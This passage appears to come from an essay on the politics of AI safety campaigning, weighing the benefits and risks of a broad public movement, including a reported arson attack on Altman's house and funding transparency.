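Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement could destroy the field's two main advantages, its reputation for expertise and the public's mild support for regulation. He also expects extinction risk to drop off the agenda once campaigners have to satisfy everyone. A 2025 poll gives him some evidence, since existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Supporters of a broad campaign use the same result to argue that existential risk needs allies to get any attention.

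A larger movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public outreach, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the proper response to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in a public chat group run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents can easily use such an attack to discredit the movement's thousands of peaceful supporters, even though one person's alleged crime is little evidence about the rest.

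Recruiting outsiders is the most direct answer to the claim that only one party or a few rich donors worry about AI. It works only if the recruits have real power and can see who is paying. Humans First had well-known conservative supporters but did not disclose enough about its funding.

A broad movement would know less about what happens inside Anthropic than METR's six researchers do, but it could help address the weakness Gyges identified. Only a law can give evaluators a right of access that a company cannot take away, and politicians are more likely to pass one if voters ask for it.
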